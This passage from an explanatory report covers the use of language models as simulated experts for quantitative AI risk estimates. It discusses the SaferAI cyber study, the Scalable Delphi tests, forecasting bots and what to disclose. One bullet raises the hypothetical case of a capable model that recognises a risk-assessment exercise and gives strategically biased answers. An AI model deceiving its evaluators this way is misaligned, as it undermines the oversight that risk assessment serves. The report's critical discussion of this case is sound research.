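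The third case in the table applies when the analyst suspects a common bias but doesn't know its direction. With four factors that have equal log standard deviations s and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the log variance of the total is

total log variance = 4s² × (1 + 3ρ)

Common causes can also correlate the factors. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. But ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and nobody has good data on them.

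A SaferAI team member acknowledged in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that the team's risk models treat all parameters as independent. Modelling the dependencies would require experts to estimate even more parameters, and the team wasn't sure that poor estimates of these would be better than assuming independence. A simple compromise is to repeat the calculation with a few assumed correlations, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5, without asking any more questions.

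A commenter on the post preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage. Experts might then allow for effects that a product of fixed factors misses, such as more people launching attacks once an attack proves profitable. The SaferAI team member replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way, but hoped to use both methods eventually. With language models, adding the direct question takes only a few more calls. A large gap between the direct answer and the product would be a reason to recheck the factors and the assumption that they are independent.

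### SaferAI's cyber risk study

SaferAI has used language models to fill in this kind of calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team estimated these factors for attacks made without AI, then how they would change as AI systems became able to solve harder tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

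Nine human experts provided the estimates for one of the nine risk models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each factor and level of AI capability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts chose this confidence level themselves, unlike a forecaster who has to give a 90% interval. They then discussed and revised their answers. Each expert had to consider up to 50 combinations of factor and capability level, which made the process too slow to repeat for every risk model.

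For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts. In a multi-step prompt, they asked it for initial estimates, an analysis of the confidence intervals and then final estimates. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware factors, so the team could compare their estimates with the human panel's.

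To combine the factors, the researchers fitted a curve to each estimate and ran a simulation in which each draw took all the factors from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves consistent differences between experts. If half the panel gives high values for all four factors, half of the simulated totals will combine four high values. Choosing a new expert for each factor would produce that combination only one time in 16. But the method can't represent an error that the whole panel shares, a particular concern when the panel is five personas using one model and one template.

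#### How the simulated experts differed

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because of these differences, the human experts' estimates implied larger increases in total risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

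The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect genuine agreement or personas that were too similar. The much larger panel of simulated economists described earlier had the same problem.

The study also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the human experts, with a mean of 0.38. The simulated experts applied uncertainty less consistently, for both probabilities and quantities. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could.

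The researchers also compared the tails, after rescaling the distributions of total risk to have the same median and interquartile range. The human experts' tails grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet observed what such systems would do. The simulated experts' tails showed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges helped make AI appear to reduce risk in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts intended part of the reduction, arguing that current AI tools could hinder some attackers. But they also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the mean.

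The curve that the study used for quantities, called a PERT distribution, shows how this can happen. It has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, and its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 200, which gives a mean of 48.3. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes things worse might raise the most likely value to 25 but give a range of 15 to 35. The mean then falls to 25, so expected harm drops by almost half even though the most likely value rose by a quarter. The PERT curve gives no probability to values above the maximum, so an expert who sets the maximum too low also excludes the extreme outcomes.

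No recorded outcomes show which panel was closer to the truth. The comparison also covers only one scenario, one language model and one main prompt, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the personas from those of the instructions. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust the tails of the eight risk models that had no human panel.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also suggest modelling extreme damage separately, because experts can't easily account for rare catastrophes when they estimate an average. SaferAI's method paper aims for results of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which is a tail estimate. Asking about the tail directly would therefore suit this goal better than deriving the tail from ranges around a best guess.

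### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more systematically. In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In the simulated version, a language model plays both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary.

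Most quantities in a risk assessment have no observable true value, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their method on a quantity they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Using the other agents' average success rate as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between the panels' predictions and the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98.

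The panels used the evidence well. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. However, the high overall correlations slightly overstate the panels' skill. One of the benchmarks has three types of task with very different success rates, and predicting only the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels' correlation within a type on that benchmark was 0.71.

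The experts' "plausibility ranges" were much less reliable than their central estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. The test was also easier than estimating a tail, because the panels could usually place the hidden agent between others they had seen. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the prompt.

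#### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with three human studies. One was a SaferAI pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Participants estimated how access to language models would change criminals' chance of succeeding at one step of an attack, from a baseline of 25% without AI. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the pilot's two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with one of them is only weak evidence of accuracy.

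The second comparison used the human estimates from SaferAI's ransomware model. The simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. The table shows their final median estimates for the most capable AI level, and the last row multiplies the two medians.

| Factor | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
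| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Replacing GPT-5.1 with Opus 4.1 makes the product 19 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts in SaferAI's own study, whereas Opus 4.1 gave far higher ones here. Analysts therefore can't assume that simulated experts always underestimate, and they can't correct them all by the same factor.

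In the third study, 22 researchers had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. But the models' distributions were skewed towards higher values and grew wider with time and warming, as the human ones did. In SaferAI's study, by contrast, the simulated experts' tails didn't consistently grow with AI capability. The sea-level prompt asked directly for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which may have helped the models produce this pattern. They may also have learned it from the human results, which were published before either model's training data ended.

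#### Personas, base models and an ambiguous question

Changing the language model affected the forecasts more than changing the persona. In the ransomware comparison, two personas on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After reading the mediator's summary, the personas on each model differed by only 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Using the final spread within one panel to measure uncertainty would therefore miss most of the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between base models instead.

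An ambiguous question had a much larger effect than either. In the background sheet for estimating ransom payments, the average payment was $550,000 and 30% of victims paid. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the average among victims who pay, all the simulated experts' estimates for the lowest capability level were within 6% of $550,000.

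The misunderstanding had changed one factor by a multiple of 3.3, which would change total harm by the same multiple. The discussion also hid the problem. One Opus 4.1 expert, which had used the intended figure, first answered $575,000 but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. The panel's spread shrank because the expert with the right interpretation had moved towards the estimates based on the wrong one.

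A wide first-round spread can mean that the experts understood the question differently. An analyst can check this by reading their written reasons, which revealed the mistake in the GPT-5.1 panel. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the experts mentioned only "modest increases" in their reasons, and the researchers found the cause in the model's longer reasoning traces.

### The case for and against simulated experts

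Language models can produce forecasts faster and more cheaply than panels of human experts. A human Delphi study typically takes three to four months and may involve several specialists who charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Each of Lorenz and Fritz's reproductions took 5 to 24 minutes per model and cost about $2 to $76.

Repeatability may be more valuable for anyone worried about wording. An analyst can ask a simulated panel the same question in ten ways, each time without its earlier answers, which human experts would remember. The analyst can also update the assessment when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent ice-sheet measurements to the sea-level prompt, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The upper tail moved less than the middle in the forecast for 2300 under high warming, where the 95th percentile fell by 13% and the median by 20%.

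Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these trade-offs. Some participants were concerned that simulated experts are new and untested, but there was also strong interest in whether they could replace or supplement human experts, mainly because few people understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biosecurity. The paper, whose authors include SaferAI staff, recommends using simulated experts only with human oversight and within a structured process like the one used for human experts.

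The paper also raises several objections:

- Simulated experts reflect their training data, including its biases and any attempts to manipulate it.
- Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and give strategically biased answers.
- Policymakers may not accept the results, even if they are as accurate as human estimates.

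The circularity objection is hard to test because a biased model and a well-informed optimist could give the same low estimate. Comparing models from several developers would help somewhat, but the models could share the bias.

Jackson and colleagues rank comparing models above comparing prompts and tasks as a priority for research on simulated experts. The persona results in *Scalable Delphi* support that ranking, but the ransom example suggests that checking how a model interprets the question is just as important.

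How good the estimates need to be depends on their use. A company choosing which of two defences to fund needs only the right ranking, and a bias that affects both options equally won't change it. A regulator deciding whether a risk is below a limit may need a cautious upper estimate. Jackson and colleagues say that many risk models are effectively lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Simulated experts whose forecasts have thin tails would lower such an estimate further. The current evidence therefore supports using simulated experts for central estimates, rankings and tests of wording. Human experts should still review any tail estimate that a safety decision depends on.

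### How people build forecasting bots

Builders of forecasting bots, which research a question and submit a forecast without human help, face these choices in practice. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in recent AI forecasting tournaments. The organisers provided a starting template that searched for news, told the model to act as a "professional forecaster" and combined several forecasts by taking their mean or median. Bots that used the template unchanged would therefore share the same prompt wording, as the four factors did in the earlier example.

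For numerical questions, the bots had to submit a full probability distribution, and builders produced these in very different ways. One asked six bots for low, middle and high scenarios, then asked for low, middle and high versions of each, and interpolated between the resulting 54 predictions. The width of the result depends heavily on how extreme the models take "low" and "high" to be. Another builder added spikes to the distribution when the bot was very sure of a particular value.

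A third builder averaged eight forecasts, weighting each by the model's confidence in it. The confidence scores clustered between 50 and 80, so he subtracted 35 from each, which brought the lowest down to 15. Before the subtraction, a forecast with a score of 80 got 1.6 times as much weight as one with a score of 50. Afterward, their scores were 45 and 15, so the first got three times as much weight. Adjustments like this can change the final spread as much as a new prompt can, but readers of the forecast don't see them.

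Few of the builders tested their bots systematically. Most commonly, they checked the output by reading it, and after the early stages they often did this only when a forecast looked odd, such as when it was far from the human crowd's. Reading the output can catch a ridiculous forecast but not a set of plausible intervals that are all slightly too narrow. One builder tested his bot on 30 to 100 past questions at about $1 each and still found the scores very noisy. His tests also used far fewer than the roughly 185 questions needed to check a 95th percentile.

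Builders also described errors that are easy to miss. One bot sometimes inserted the wrong text into its prompt template, and the model still returned a forecast, which was probably worse but didn't look broken. Builders should therefore save the full prompt the model received, since the template alone wouldn't show the wrong text.

Elaborate designs often failed to improve accuracy. The bot with 54 predictions and the one with adjusted confidence weights were among the less competitive in the group, and the builder of one of the best bots said that his attempts at "something fancy" usually made it worse. This evidence comes from only 15 interviews, all with prizewinners, so it is suggestive but not a reliable comparison of methods. Dhawka and colleagues leave how people use such forecasts to future research.

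### How users respond to a range

A forecast's effect also depends on the person reading it. A wide range might make a user more cautious, or it might lead them to ignore the forecast or look only at its midpoint. No published experiment appears to have given people the same central forecast from an AI system with ranges of different widths and measured how their decisions changed.

Related studies suggest that AI advice can make people feel less uncertain. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to decline to answer when nothing was at stake. It also raised their confidence by about 46 points without stakes and 36 points with them. Even wrong advice made people more willing to answer.

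*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that in planning tasks, people who relied more on AI advice gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI, regardless of their initial confidence. A quarter of the plans they submitted after receiving advice were more than 80% similar to the advice.

Neither study varied the width of a forecast, so they don't show whether a wider range would have prevented the extra confidence. Researchers could test this by showing people a forecast with a median of 100 and a range of either 50 to 200 or 25 to 400, then asking them to choose how much stock to order or insurance to buy. Another group should see only the median, and another should see the chance of exceeding the relevant threshold. Until then, designers of decision aids should show that chance, because readers can't work it out from two bounds.

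### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a risk estimate from a language model should give readers enough information to reproduce it and see how much the tail depends on the prompt.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | Every message exactly as the model received it, including personas, supplied documents, suggested numbers and the requested confidence level |
| Model version | The exact version, date, temperature, reasoning setting and search tools |
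| Runs | The number of runs per prompt, any refusals or invalid answers, and how the analyst combined the rest |
| Alternative wordings | The full text of each one, including those the analyst tried and rejected |
| Tail estimates | The probability beyond a threshold fixed in advance, for every wording and model, with the lowest and highest values |
| Calculation | The fitted curves, assumed correlations and any corrections, with results before and after correction |

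For simulated panels, the report should also include the answers given before the discussion. For risks such as biological attacks, publishing every prompt and parameter could help someone cause harm. Jackson and colleagues suggest publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. The report can usually include the range of tail estimates even if it has to leave out the prompts.

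That range should appear next to the main estimate, because it can determine whether the forecast is enough to make a decision. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%. If the estimates run from 3% to 9%, the purchase is justified under every wording tested. If they run from 0.3% to 8.6%, the answer depends on which prompt the analyst used, and the decision maker needs better evidence about the tail.
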